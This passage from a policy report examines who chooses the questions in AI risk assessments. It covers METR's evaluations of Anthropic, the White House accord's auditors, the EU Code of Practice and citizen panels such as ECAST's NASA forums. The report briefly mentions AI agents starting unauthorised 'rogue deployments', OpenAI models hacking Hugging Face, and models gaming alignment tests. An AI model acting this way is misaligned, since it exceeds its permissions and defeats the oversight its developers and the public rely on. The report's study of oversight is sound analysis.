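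So far, most outside work on company risk reports has consisted of checking the companies' claims. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The earliest, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the claim that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, but it had chosen the claim, the models and the kind of harm.

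All five reviews concern sabotage, misalignment or automated research, the subjects METR knows best. None covers biological weapons, where Anthropic later had to correct its February rating. A reviewer might have missed that error too, since it came from a filter setting that nobody had mentioned, but a reviewer who reads only some chapters can't vouch for the others.

Independent evaluators who check a developer's risk assessment can still influence which questions the next one covers. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in a way that resembles an earlier METR recommendation, though the developer decides whether to take such advice.

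### A question METR chose for itself

METR's Frontier Risk Report is an example of an evaluator choosing the subject of an assessment. METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission) and how hard it would be to stop. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

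None of the four companies could have answered this question about the others. METR also tied its assessment to a period of time rather than a product launch, so it could include models the public had never used. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before it answers), and private information about how they used and monitored AI.

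METR itself excluded some questions. The report was about AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, so it did not assess how criminals might use them. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an online summary, lists "indirect undermining of human control" as outside the scope. METR also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the four companies, so readers could not use the report to tell which was most careful.

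METR had more freedom to publish than under some of its earlier agreements, which required a company's approval before it could publish an evaluation. This time METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which of its secrets could be made public, and METR wrote the public report without needing anyone's approval. The companies saw a draft a week in advance, and METR made minor edits in response.

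But any company could leave without the public knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its private information. Suppose an evaluator invites five companies, and the one with the worst problems drops out. The published report covers four companies and looks the same as if the evaluator had invited only those four. There is no sign that this happened in METR's pilot, but readers of a future report on the same terms couldn't rule it out. Publishing the list of participants at the start would solve the problem, if companies still agreed to take part.

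METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. Leaving out any one such claim is reasonable, but over many reports an evaluator that needs to be invited back may also start to avoid unflattering questions, and readers would have no way of noticing.

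### The White House accord

In autumn 2026 the largest American companies promised to accept outside checking. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later announcements list under its parent company, SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI.

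Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
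- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

In this scheme, the outsider checks the company's work. An auditor who finds that a company's controls against biological misuse work well has done the job, even if the company has ignored some other serious harm. The accord names a few subjects, so companies don't have complete freedom, but those subjects closely resemble the ones developers had already chosen.

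The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed that each must hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and put minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. Auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they are meant to check against exist. They have no deadline for finishing.

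Each company also hires its own auditor. If six auditors use six definitions of a working control, their verdicts will not be comparable, and a company could look for the auditor with the easiest definition. Companies have the same incentive when they hire financial auditors, which is one reason those auditors work to common accounting standards.

### Desks, logins and redactions

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore thinks outsiders should see the evidence and report what they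 conclude.

Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

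A company with a veto can keep an entire assessment secret, while one with only a right to redact must let the conclusion be published but can hide the reasons for it. METR's terms for its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed partly addressed this problem by letting METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

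Redaction affects some questions much more than others. METR could tell the public that it thought the danger from Anthropic's July models was low. It is much harder to say publicly why research had sped up, because the explanation may be a trade secret. An evaluator who wants to publish something useful therefore has a reason to prefer questions with short answers.

Access limits the questions too, because an evaluator can't investigate what it can't see. The table gives an example for each of four levels.

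| What the evaluator gets | A question it can investigate | A question that remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | What can customers make the model do? | Does the company use a more dangerous model internally? |
| A draft risk report and supporting documents | Does this evidence support the company's rating? | Did the company leave out evidence against it? |
| Internal models and private briefings | What can unreleased models do? | Do staff follow the rules in the briefing? |
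| A desk and a login at one company | Do staff follow the rules in practice? | Is this company more careful than its competitors? |

Greater access doesn't help an evaluator who lacks the skill to use it. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Deep access can make tests harder to repeat, because a second team without the same access can't check the work.

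### Whether METR can check Anthropic

In September Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. In the newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) calls this comparison badly misleading and argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for the job.

The objection that METR is not independent starts from its own disclosures. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges thinks the METR staff who deal with Anthropic would probably have to step aside under the same standard.

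Money is a less clear problem. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. Gyges also points to a $10 million grant to METR from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits there is no proof. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If that includes the RAND grant, the grant is about a seventh of the total, so losing it would hurt METR but probably not close it.

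The best reply to doubts about METR's independence is its published work. In both of its reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR publicly disagreed with the company, which a friendly evaluator could easily have avoided. But it also agreed both times that the overall risk was low. Outsiders can't tell whether that agreement came from the evidence or from beliefs the two organisations share, particularly when they can't see most of the evidence.

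METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Working full-time, the six people now at Anthropic could complete nine or ten studies a year the size of METR's study of the company's research speed. That many studies would be useful, but they would fall far short of continuous supervision. The limit also makes the choice of questions more important, because a team that can investigate only ten things a year has to ignore almost everything else.

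The strongest objection is that outside evaluators lack authority. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges says Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable oversight powers. Henry Papadatos, the executive director of SaferAI, made the same complaint about voluntary reporting in general. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), he says that what the companies do is good but "only based on their goodwill".

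Ending the arrangement would embarrass Anthropic, since the company announced it publicly and journalists would notice if METR's staff disappeared. But embarrassment is a weak protection when a delayed release could cost a company billions of dollars. Gyges is right that METR is nothing like a bank regulator, and it can't make Anthropic fix a problem. Still, a flat "no" to the question in the essay's title goes too far, because METR can tell people that something is wrong and has given the public information they would not otherwise have.

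### Whether there is anything to audit yet

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity and not for METR, raises a different worry. An auditor compares a claim with a standard, and Cotra argues that AI companies don't yet make claims precise enough to check. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to game such tests. Under these conditions, an auditor who certified a company's "low" risk rating would be giving a second opinion on the rating rather than verifying it.

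Cotra wants outside investigators to produce evidence instead. They would form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. This is an argument for letting evaluators choose their questions. Cotra expects three benefits:

- Companies could copy one another's safety methods, since competitors learn about each other's work mainly from what is public.
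- Scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards. They are exposed to the risk but gain much less than company employees do from fast progress.
- Readers could judge the evaluators and spot any that were too friendly to the company.

The last of these is also the best available answer to Gyges. An evaluator's friendships matter less if readers can see the evidence and check whether the conclusions follow.

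Cotra cites METR's report on the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face as an example of how this can work. METR did not publish its prompts or code, but Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as the investigators could. METR's assessment of Anthropic six weeks after the essay was heavily redacted, which shows how hard this is to repeat. The redactions also point to a problem with Cotra's first benefit, since a description detailed enough for a competitor to copy a safety method may also reveal how the company builds its models.

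Cotra acknowledges that auditing has value and objects mainly to starting with it. The objection is convincing for broad risk ratings but much less so for simple facts about safeguards. An auditor can check whether a company's biology filters are on for every group of users without a science of misalignment. Anthropic's contractors worked without those filters for almost a year, and a routine check of the settings might have caught this within weeks. The auditors hired under the accord could start with such checks while researchers work out what the larger claims should be.

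### A small pool of evaluators

Few people have the skills to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them know one another. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good and have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

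A lead outside investigator in the Hugging Face investigation is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined only after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to judge what models can do.

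These replies deal with favouritism, but a group can be honest and still share blind spots. People who came into the field because they feared losing control of AI will tend to investigate loss of control. The 2023 AI Impacts survey gives a rough idea of what a broader group of specialists would add. The five scenarios that worried AI researchers most overlap only partly with the harms that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI chose to track.

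| Scenario | Researchers who thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern | Place in the three developers' own frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| False information, such as deepfakes | 86% | Only where it overlaps with manipulation |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 79% | Google DeepMind tracks manipulation; OpenAI dropped persuasion |
| Dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses | 73% | All three track biological weapons |
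| Authoritarian rulers controlling their populations | 73% | Not tracked |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% | Not tracked |

The comparison doesn't prove that the developers chose badly. The researchers rated how much concern each scenario deserved, not how many people it could kill. Inequality depends on the whole economy, so testing one model would reveal little about it. Control by authoritarian rulers is harder to dismiss, because a tester could measure how well a model identifies dissidents from their messages, and the harm could be enormous and hard to reverse.

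Widening the pool can replace one bias with another. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations look only at performance. Accenture has no reputation for effective altruism, but it helps businesses adopt Claude, so it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. They would have the expertise, but also a strong incentive to find fault.

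Government testers may not be fully independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US testing centre CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department.

### How the EU set its questions jointly

A mixed panel tries to deal with bias by including people whose biases differ. The largest attempt in frontier AI was the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which began in September 2024. The nearly 1,000 participants included developers, other businesses, researchers, civil society groups and copyright holders. They worked in four groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance.

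Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, wrote the text. The AI Office chose them, and they had to be independent of the developers. They published three drafts and collected comments from the participants on each before the final version appeared in July 2025. A very large group could therefore raise questions, but the chairs and vice-chairs decided which ones to keep.

The first draft of the Code listed six risks that every developer must assess, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final Code lists four and omits both. Discrimination is now one of the examples that developers must consider, and automated research is now a capability that can contribute to other risks. Anthropic's own policy has a threshold for automated research, so on this subject the joint process required less than one developer had already promised.

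Critics saw the developers' influence in changes like these. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that the developers' separate workshops with the chairs gave them an unfair advantage. The chairs also had a practical reason to listen to developers, because signing the Code is voluntary and it would have achieved little if nobody signed.

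There are also good reasons to keep the list short. A developer can study four risks properly but might cover twenty only superficially. And the developers didn't get everything they might have wanted, since manipulation is on the list. The process produced a compromise, and outsiders can't tell from the final text how much of it came from evidence and how much from bargaining.

The AI Act also provides for a permanent scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, selected by the Commission. If the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a specific risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a formal alert, which can lead the office to demand documents or evaluate the model. Unlike METR, the panel doesn't need a developer's invitation, and it could do more about a problem once it found one. But it needs some evidence before it can raise an alert and has nobody working inside the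 companies, so METR's staff at Anthropic might notice a problem much sooner.

### Compromise and the power to appoint

Even a panel with no lobbyists has to turn many opinions into one list, and its method for doing so can determine which harms are included. Suppose twelve experts score each possible harm from 0 to 10. All twelve give cyberattack a 6, so its average is 6. Dependence on chatbots gets a 10 from the four experts who have studied it and a 3 from the other eight, who know little about it, so its average is about 5.3. If the list has room for only one more harm, the panel will choose cyberattack, although a third of its members think dependence is as serious as a harm can be.

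That is a mistake if the four know something the others don't, but not if they have exaggerated the importance of their own subject. A panel can at least publish the spread of scores along with the average, so that readers see the disagreement. It could also reserve a place on the list for a harm that a strong minority wants included.

Medicine offers some evidence that mixed panels ask different questions. The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) compared the treatments in these panels' questions with those in registered trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments in the panels' questions, 37% in trials without commercial sponsors and 86% in trials with commercial sponsors.

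The last figure matters most for AI, because it suggests that removing the company's influence isn't enough to make researchers ask what patients and their doctors would ask. Independent AI evaluators could also ask different questions from the ones people at risk would ask. Mixed groups chose different questions, but the comparison doesn't show that answering them improved anyone's health. The analogy to AI is also limited because patients have experienced their illness, while nobody has experienced a pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help.

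Whoever appoints a panel can also shape its list without discussing a single harm. A White House that prefers companies to police themselves would probably choose different experts than the European Commission would, and each group could believe that its list was neutral. Fixed terms and published reasons for each appointment would help. Sharing the appointments between bodies that want different things would help more, but the members would then disagree more from the start and have more to bargain over.

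## What happens when members of the public set the questions

Choosing a panel's members by lot is one way to stop a government or company from filling it with allies. Participatory technology assessment often starts this way, with ordinary citizens who have no particular stake in the technology. But a randomly chosen panel can still end up discussing questions someone else wrote, and citizen exercises vary widely in how many of the questions they let citizens set.

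### A panel that writes its own questions

In the mid-1980s the Danish government set up the Danish Board of Technology to assess how new technologies would affect society. The board developed the consensus conference to involve citizens. *The Danish Consensus Conference*, an evaluation of the format, describes panels of 12 to 16 people who spend two weekends preparing for a public conference.

In a consensus conference, members of the public first get an information pack. While preparing, they learn about the subject, decide what to ask and choose which experts and interested parties will answer them at the conference. Afterwards they write a joint document, without taking a majority vote or bargaining over the text. *Consensus Conference*, Involve's guide to the method, stresses that the citizens define the main points of the debate. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of such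 projects, 14 people met for four days in March 1999 to consider the rules and ethics of genetically modified food.

Politicians have sometimes acted soon after a conference. After a 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, the Danish parliament decided not to fund gene technology in animals under a research programme. The panel may have influenced that decision, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

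Panel members have more control here than in most other methods, but the organisers still choose the broad subject and write the information pack. If the subject were AI and biological weapons, a panel could ask who would compensate the victims of an attack, or whether companies should release such models at all, but it would probably never discuss how chatbots affect children.

A small panel can also miss a concern by chance. If one person in twenty has a particular concern, a random panel of 14 has about a 49% chance (0.95^14) of including nobody who has it. For a panel of 90, the chance is about 1%.

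### How ECAST frames a problem

The Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology network, or ECAST, works with larger groups. It links American universities, science museums and policy organisations, and by 2021 had held 40 citizen deliberations with about 2,100 people. *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues, 2021) describes its method, which has three phases and typically takes 18 months to three years.

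The first phase is problem framing. Groups of 15 to 20 citizens in two or three places discuss their hopes and concerns with very little briefing. They often start with a wider subject than the technology, such as transport in general for a project on driverless cars. The organisers introduce background material and the issues that experts have raised only after this discussion. At a separate workshop, experts and interest groups respond to what the citizens said and suggest which questions need public discussion. The organisers use this input to write the questions and briefing materials, which they test on a small group.

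The next step is the deliberation, a day-long meeting of 80 to 100 people. Participants usually receive $100 and get their briefing two weeks ahead. They sit at tables of six to eight with a neutral facilitator. In each session they watch a short video, discuss the subject, complete a group activity and write their reasons on individual worksheets.

In the last phase, ECAST presents early results to another workshop of experts and interest groups, who suggest what to analyse further. It then reports to decision-makers. The organisers collect more material than they have time to analyse, so the workshop gives experts a second chance to influence which of the citizens' views get attention.

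Citizens have less control in this method than in a consensus conference. They supply much of the material for the questions, but the organisers write the final versions that the larger group answers.

### NASA's asteroid forums

ECAST ran its best-documented project before it added the open discussions with citizens. In 2014 NASA was planning to bring an asteroid, or a boulder from one, into orbit around the moon so that astronauts could study it. NASA worked with ECAST to find out what ordinary people thought about this mission and about protecting the Earth from asteroids.

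ECAST's social scientists began with broad questions about the whole initiative. NASA's programme leads took these as a challenge to the mission, which was already controversial among scientists, and the disagreement could have ended the project. The NASA team was determined to ask how to capture an asteroid rather than why NASA should. *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (Farooque and Kessler, 2023) covers both sides, since Farooque coordinated ECAST and Kessler ran the NASA programme that brought it in.

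The forums took place that November, with 98 people in Phoenix and 88 in Boston. ECAST chose participants to match the populations of their states and limited the number of space professionals and enthusiasts, whose views NASA already knew. *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) reports the votes.

| Most popular option | Boston | Phoenix | Both cities |
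|---|---|---|---|
| Look for asteroids from space, not just from the ground | 88.6% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| Collect a boulder from a large asteroid, not a whole small asteroid | 90.7% | 62.4% | 76.0% |
| Send a crew to orbit Mars, with robots exploring, before any landing | 57.3% | 40.2% | 48.0% |

The two cities used the same materials, but their votes on the boulder differed by 28 percentage points. Boston's result alone would have suggested that the public was almost unanimous. Kaplan and colleagues later called the preference for this option "nearly unanimous", which overstates a combined vote of 76%. People had also just discussed the choice with others at their table, so their 179 votes are weaker evidence of public opinion than 179 independent answers would be.

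Participants handled difficult material well. They came up with twice as many plausible problems in governing planetary defence as the background material listed. Across ten scenarios of an approaching asteroid, they chose a nuclear explosion more often than any other defence, though many struggled with the ethics of it.

NASA received early results from the forums before it decided, and announced in early 2015 that it would collect a boulder. It isn't clear how much the forums influenced the decision. Kessler says the results were not among the final criteria, although NASA's leaders asked for a summary. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, thought public support may have "pushed it over the threshold", but he had expected people to choose the boulder anyway.

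The forums may have had more effect on planetary defence. According to Kaplan and colleagues, a NASA official said in 2018 that the participants' emphasis on planetary defence had influenced the creation of an office dedicated to it. The Federation of American Scientists says only that the forums seem to have helped. NASA cancelled the asteroid initiative in 2017 and had held no more forums of this kind by late 2022.

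Critics objected to how NASA had framed the choice. Cowing (2015) complained in *NASA Pays For Decision Making Advice On A Decision It Already Made* that forum participants seemed to have seen only NASA's material, although Congress and many planetary scientists doubted the value of the Asteroid Redirect Mission. Cowing first wrote that the forums came too late to matter, then added that NASA had received some results before its decision. The Taming Complexity blog post *Why NASA's Asteroid Redirect Mission Failed* argues that a 2012 study had already set the mission's purpose.

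The criticism of the framing is fair, because participants could choose between two versions of a mission but had no vote on whether NASA should fly it. This is like asking citizens whether a twofold or threefold uplift from an AI model should trigger safeguards, without asking whether to build the model. Kaplan and colleagues accept that NASA's priorities made the framing too narrow. In later projects, on driverless cars and on research into reflecting sunlight back into space, ECAST let people choose not to go ahead.

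### Two British debates on GM food

In 2003, when the government was deciding whether to allow commercial GM crops, Britain held a national debate called *GM Nation?*. Its organisers' first objective was "to allow the public to frame the issues". They began with nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight of them for members of the public not already involved in the subject. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, these workshops helped put choice, uncertainty, trust and the need for information on the agenda.

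The main debate lasted six weeks. The organisers estimated that about 20,000 people attended open meetings, and they collected 36,553 responses to a questionnaire with 13 standard questions about attitudes. They also recruited another 77 people to reflect the population. These people met twice in small closed groups and looked into the subject during the two weeks in between.

The organisers reported widespread unease and little support for growing GM crops soon. But their independent evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, found in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005) that the participants were more negative about GM food than the British public. According to press reports collected in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*, the official report had concluded that more than four in five people were against GM crops, while the evaluators found 36% opposed,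 13% in support and 39% undecided.

The closed groups were also less hostile to GM crops. Just over half of the people in the open debate wanted none in Britain under any circumstances, while the closed groups preferred to wait. After two weeks researching the subject, the closed groups were more convinced of the medical benefits and also more worried about the risks.

Much of the trouble came from how the organisers counted opinions, rather than from letting the public frame the issues. Campaigners at an open meeting can ask excellent questions even though few people are campaigners, but their opinions don't show how many other people agree with them. A citizens' exercise on AI could therefore let anyone suggest possible harms, as long as a representative group ranks them.

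The government also ran reviews of the science and the economics separately from the debate, which made it harder to discuss them together with people's social concerns. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues blamed the debate's flaws partly on political pressure and a shortage of time and money, but also on a lack of expertise in designing such events. Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had only minor influence, because the government later set its policy on other grounds, with no clear input from the results.

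In 2010, two members of the steering group for another British dialogue resigned over how the organisers had set the question. The Food Standards Agency, the country's food safety regulator, planned to spend £500,000 on the dialogue, called "Food: the use of GM". Helen Wallace, director of the campaign group GeneWatch UK, resigned in May and called the process a PR exercise for the GM industry. The Ecologist's *FSA accused of running PR exercise for GM industry* reports the complaint that the process ignored key issues about GM animal feed and labelling.

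Brian Wynne, the group's vice-chair and an expert on public understanding of science, resigned soon afterwards. Lancaster University's *Resignation of Professor Brian Wynne from the Steering Group* (2010) lists his reasons. Wynne objected to an "obsessive focus" on GM that left out other approaches to global food security, and to treating the subject as purely scientific. People asked only about GM can support or oppose it, but they can't easily argue that wasting less food would do more good. Wynne also rejected the assumption that every question from the public has an expert answer.

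The agency replied that it was "business as usual" because 11 members remained, Fruitnet reported. It could also have argued that a dialogue about the whole food system would be too vague to help a regulator decide about GM. Nobody found out which side was right. According to Farmers Weekly's *GM dialogue project abandoned*, ministers in a new government ended the project in its existing form and began a review of past dialogues.

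### Asking the public which AI risks to test

In 2023, an exercise by the Collective Intelligence Project came close to letting the public set questions for AI developers. The organisation tried to find out which risks of language models Americans wanted measured and reduced, and planned to turn the answers into evaluations (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results and respond.

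Over two weeks in June, 1,000 people completed a sentence about what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". As a group, they matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. They saw two possible endings at a time, chose the one they preferred and could add their own. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 endings, and participants wrote the other 44.

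The five highest-ranked statements all came from participants. If authorship made no difference to the ranking, this would happen about three times in a thousand. This suggests that the organisers' list missed something, or at least that participants worded their statements better. But participants' statements were added later, so people probably compared them less often, and scores based on fewer comparisons are more likely to be very high or very low.

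When the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance scored higher than any specific type of risk. Misuse was the highest-ranked risk, and dangers from advanced AI, such as systems "taking over", came sixth overall. The organisers had planned to identify risks to test for, but many participants cared more about who would be in charge of managing them.

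The main new test proposed was for overreliance, which means depending too much on AI or trusting it when you shouldn't. The evidence for this proposal is weaker than the report suggests. The top-ranked statement combined two ideas, that people should fully understand AI and that "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern", so someone who voted for it might have cared about only the first. The report places tests for overreliance in the category for AI's effects on thinking, which came twelfth out of 15. Much of the detail came from a meeting between OpenAI and six participants, one of whom compared chatbots to the GPS devices that have made people stop memorising routes.

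The organisers also removed some statements, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", because they could not act on them. That made sense for an exercise about designing tests, but it meant that the exercise, like NASA's forums, left out people who opposed the whole project.

OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed "more thorough evaluation" and said it was committed to research in line with the recommendations, but it didn't promise a particular test or give a date. In October 2025 the company said it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard safety tests, but it presented this as part of its work with mental health experts. The participants in 2023 had ranked a related worry, about people becoming too attached to chatbots as partners or friends, among their five lowest statements.

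Other public panels have discussed AI more broadly. In late 2023 the campaign group Connected by Data took 11 members of the public to events around Britain's AI Safety Summit. This People's Panel on AI recommended a global body to govern AI, help for workers and a larger role for citizens. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, gave 60 randomly selected people three weekends to discuss AI, and they produced nine messages for policymakers. Both groups gave general advice on AI policy, which a tester would still have had to turn into questions.

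The PARTICIP-AI study of 2024 surveyed 295 people about possible uses of AI and what could go wrong with them. They were more interested in uses for personal life and society than in the business uses that dominate AI development. They also described harms that complemented experts' lists, such as a loss of trust in institutions. The study also had them consider the harm of not developing a use, which most risk assessments leave out, and this affected their judgement of whether to go ahead.

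Public input has had a more direct effect on rules for chatbot behaviour. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. Only about half of the ideas overlapped with the company's own principles. In August 2025 OpenAI compared its published rules for model behaviour with the views of about 1,000 people around the world and changed some of the rules. Developers can therefore use public input when they want to, but none of these exercises is known to have led a developer or regulator to add a dangerous-capability evaluation.

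### Different questions, better questions and acceptance

Supporters of citizen panels claim that lay people ask different questions than experts do, that their questions are better, and that involving them makes the results more acceptable. The evidence is much stronger for the first claim than for the other two.

ECAST compared lay and expert concerns in 2017. It asked people in Baltimore and in Cumberland, a small city in rural Maryland, about driverless cars before giving them much information. They raised many of the issues that the organisers had found in the expert literature and some new ones, but their priorities were different. The two groups therefore differed mostly in emphasis, which matters when a developer can run only a few tests. The 2023 exercise with OpenAI provides weaker evidence of how lay and expert concerns differ, since no group of experts ranked the same statements.

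A representative lay panel has an obvious advantage in writing questions that reflect what the public cares about, but there is little evidence either way on whether its questions catch real harms that others miss. *Analysis of a normative framework* (2008) cites an earlier review of public engagement exercises that found little compelling evidence for their commonly assumed advantages.

A fair test would have lay people and experts list harms separately, then check years later which had occurred. The low ranking of attachment to chatbots is a reason for caution, because such attachment became a concern for OpenAI within about two years. Most participants had probably never met anyone with that problem. Lay people may be good at describing harms they already see around them but no better than anyone else at predicting new ones.

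The claim that public involvement makes decisions more acceptable often relies on how participants felt. Those at NASA's forums were highly satisfied, and most participants in *GM Nation?* who went to the early workshops and main meetings enjoyed them. But the satisfaction of the 186 people at NASA's forums can't make a decision acceptable to a public that has never heard of them. An exercise can even increase mistrust. Some participants in *GM Nation?* became cynical about its purpose because it had no clear link to policy, and Wynne expected the 2010 dialogue to make people more mistrustful.

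A developer that runs a panel to make its model more acceptable has a reason to avoid the questions most likely to make people reject the model. When a team of Harvard scientists approached ECAST about a deliberation on their planned sunlight experiment, ECAST was wary of this risk and proposed a broader deliberation that included opponents.

### Briefings, secrecy, speed and uptake

Even a panel that writes its own questions may only repeat what its briefing materials suggest. Kaplan and colleagues admit that briefing people always has some framing effect. At NASA's forums, participants first preferred a US-led partnership for finding asteroids. After working through impact scenarios, they most often chose an international consortium that included NASA for stopping an impact. They may have learned from the scenarios or been steered by them.

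ECAST's main safeguard is to compare the results with what people said before any briefing. This works well for concerns that appear early, because the briefing materials can't have caused them. When a concern appears only later, the comparison can't show whether the materials informed people or steered them. Organisers could test this by giving a randomly chosen half of the tables a briefing written by the project's critics. If both halves raised the same questions, the objection that the briefing steers participants would be much weaker.

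Secrecy is a harder problem, because developers won't tell a hundred strangers about weaknesses in their internal monitoring, and citizens can't ask about an unreleased model they don't know exists. But citizens can still decide how much a rigged election matters without seeing any secrets. A small panel could sign confidentiality agreements, but then it couldn't fully explain its choices to everyone else. Citizens are therefore better placed to choose which harms to assess than to design tasks or judge internal evidence.

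Cowing's sharpest question about the NASA forums was why anyone needs NASA if lightly briefed novices can choose whether to deflect an asteroid with a nuclear device or a collision. This is a good objection to asking citizens to make technical choices, and it would apply equally to having them design a virology test. It is a much weaker objection to asking them which disasters they most want to prevent.

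Citizen exercises also take time. ECAST's full method can take longer than a frontier model stays at the frontier. Faster exercises are possible. ECAST held the NASA forums six months after the two teams first met to plan them, and the Collective Intelligence Project collected its votes in two weeks. Speed has drawbacks, though, because the NASA project skipped the open discussions and the online vote gave most people no chance to deliberate. A panel that met every year or two could keep a list of harms up to date, but it couldn't review each new model. Money is a smaller obstacle. ECAST offered to run its NASA pilot for under $200,000, about a tenth of the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial.

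The most damaging objection is that decision-makers rarely use the results. Promising in advance to consider them may help. Before a public deliberation on a proposed biobank in British Columbia, the project's leaders committed to considering the participants' suggestions in their policy discussions. Kaplan and colleagues found that results were most useful when a project was directly linked to a decision and had a supporter inside the organisation.

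Linking a public forum to a real decision can also narrow the questions it considers. NASA's involvement gave the forums a chance to influence a real mission, but it also kept the mission's purpose off the agenda. ECAST's independent project on sunlight research let people reject the research altogether, but it was not tied to a particular decision, and ECAST could trace no effect from it over a similar period. An AI developer that hosted a citizens' panel could give it the same kind of influence as the NASA forums had, but could also keep broad questions about its plans out of the discussion.

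## Proposals for dividing the choices between developers, governments, experts and the public

No single group is well placed to make every choice in a risk assessment, so several research teams have proposed ways to divide the choices.

### Sorting tests by who should write them

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of developing a test. It is a memo written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford.

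| Who develops the test | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute alone | Independent, secure, can use classified information | Expensive, does little to build up other evaluators |
| A government institute with hired experts | Specialist skills, can use classified information | Expensive, takes coordination |
| Third parties with grants | Room to experiment, several teams can repeat the work | Less oversight and public accountability |
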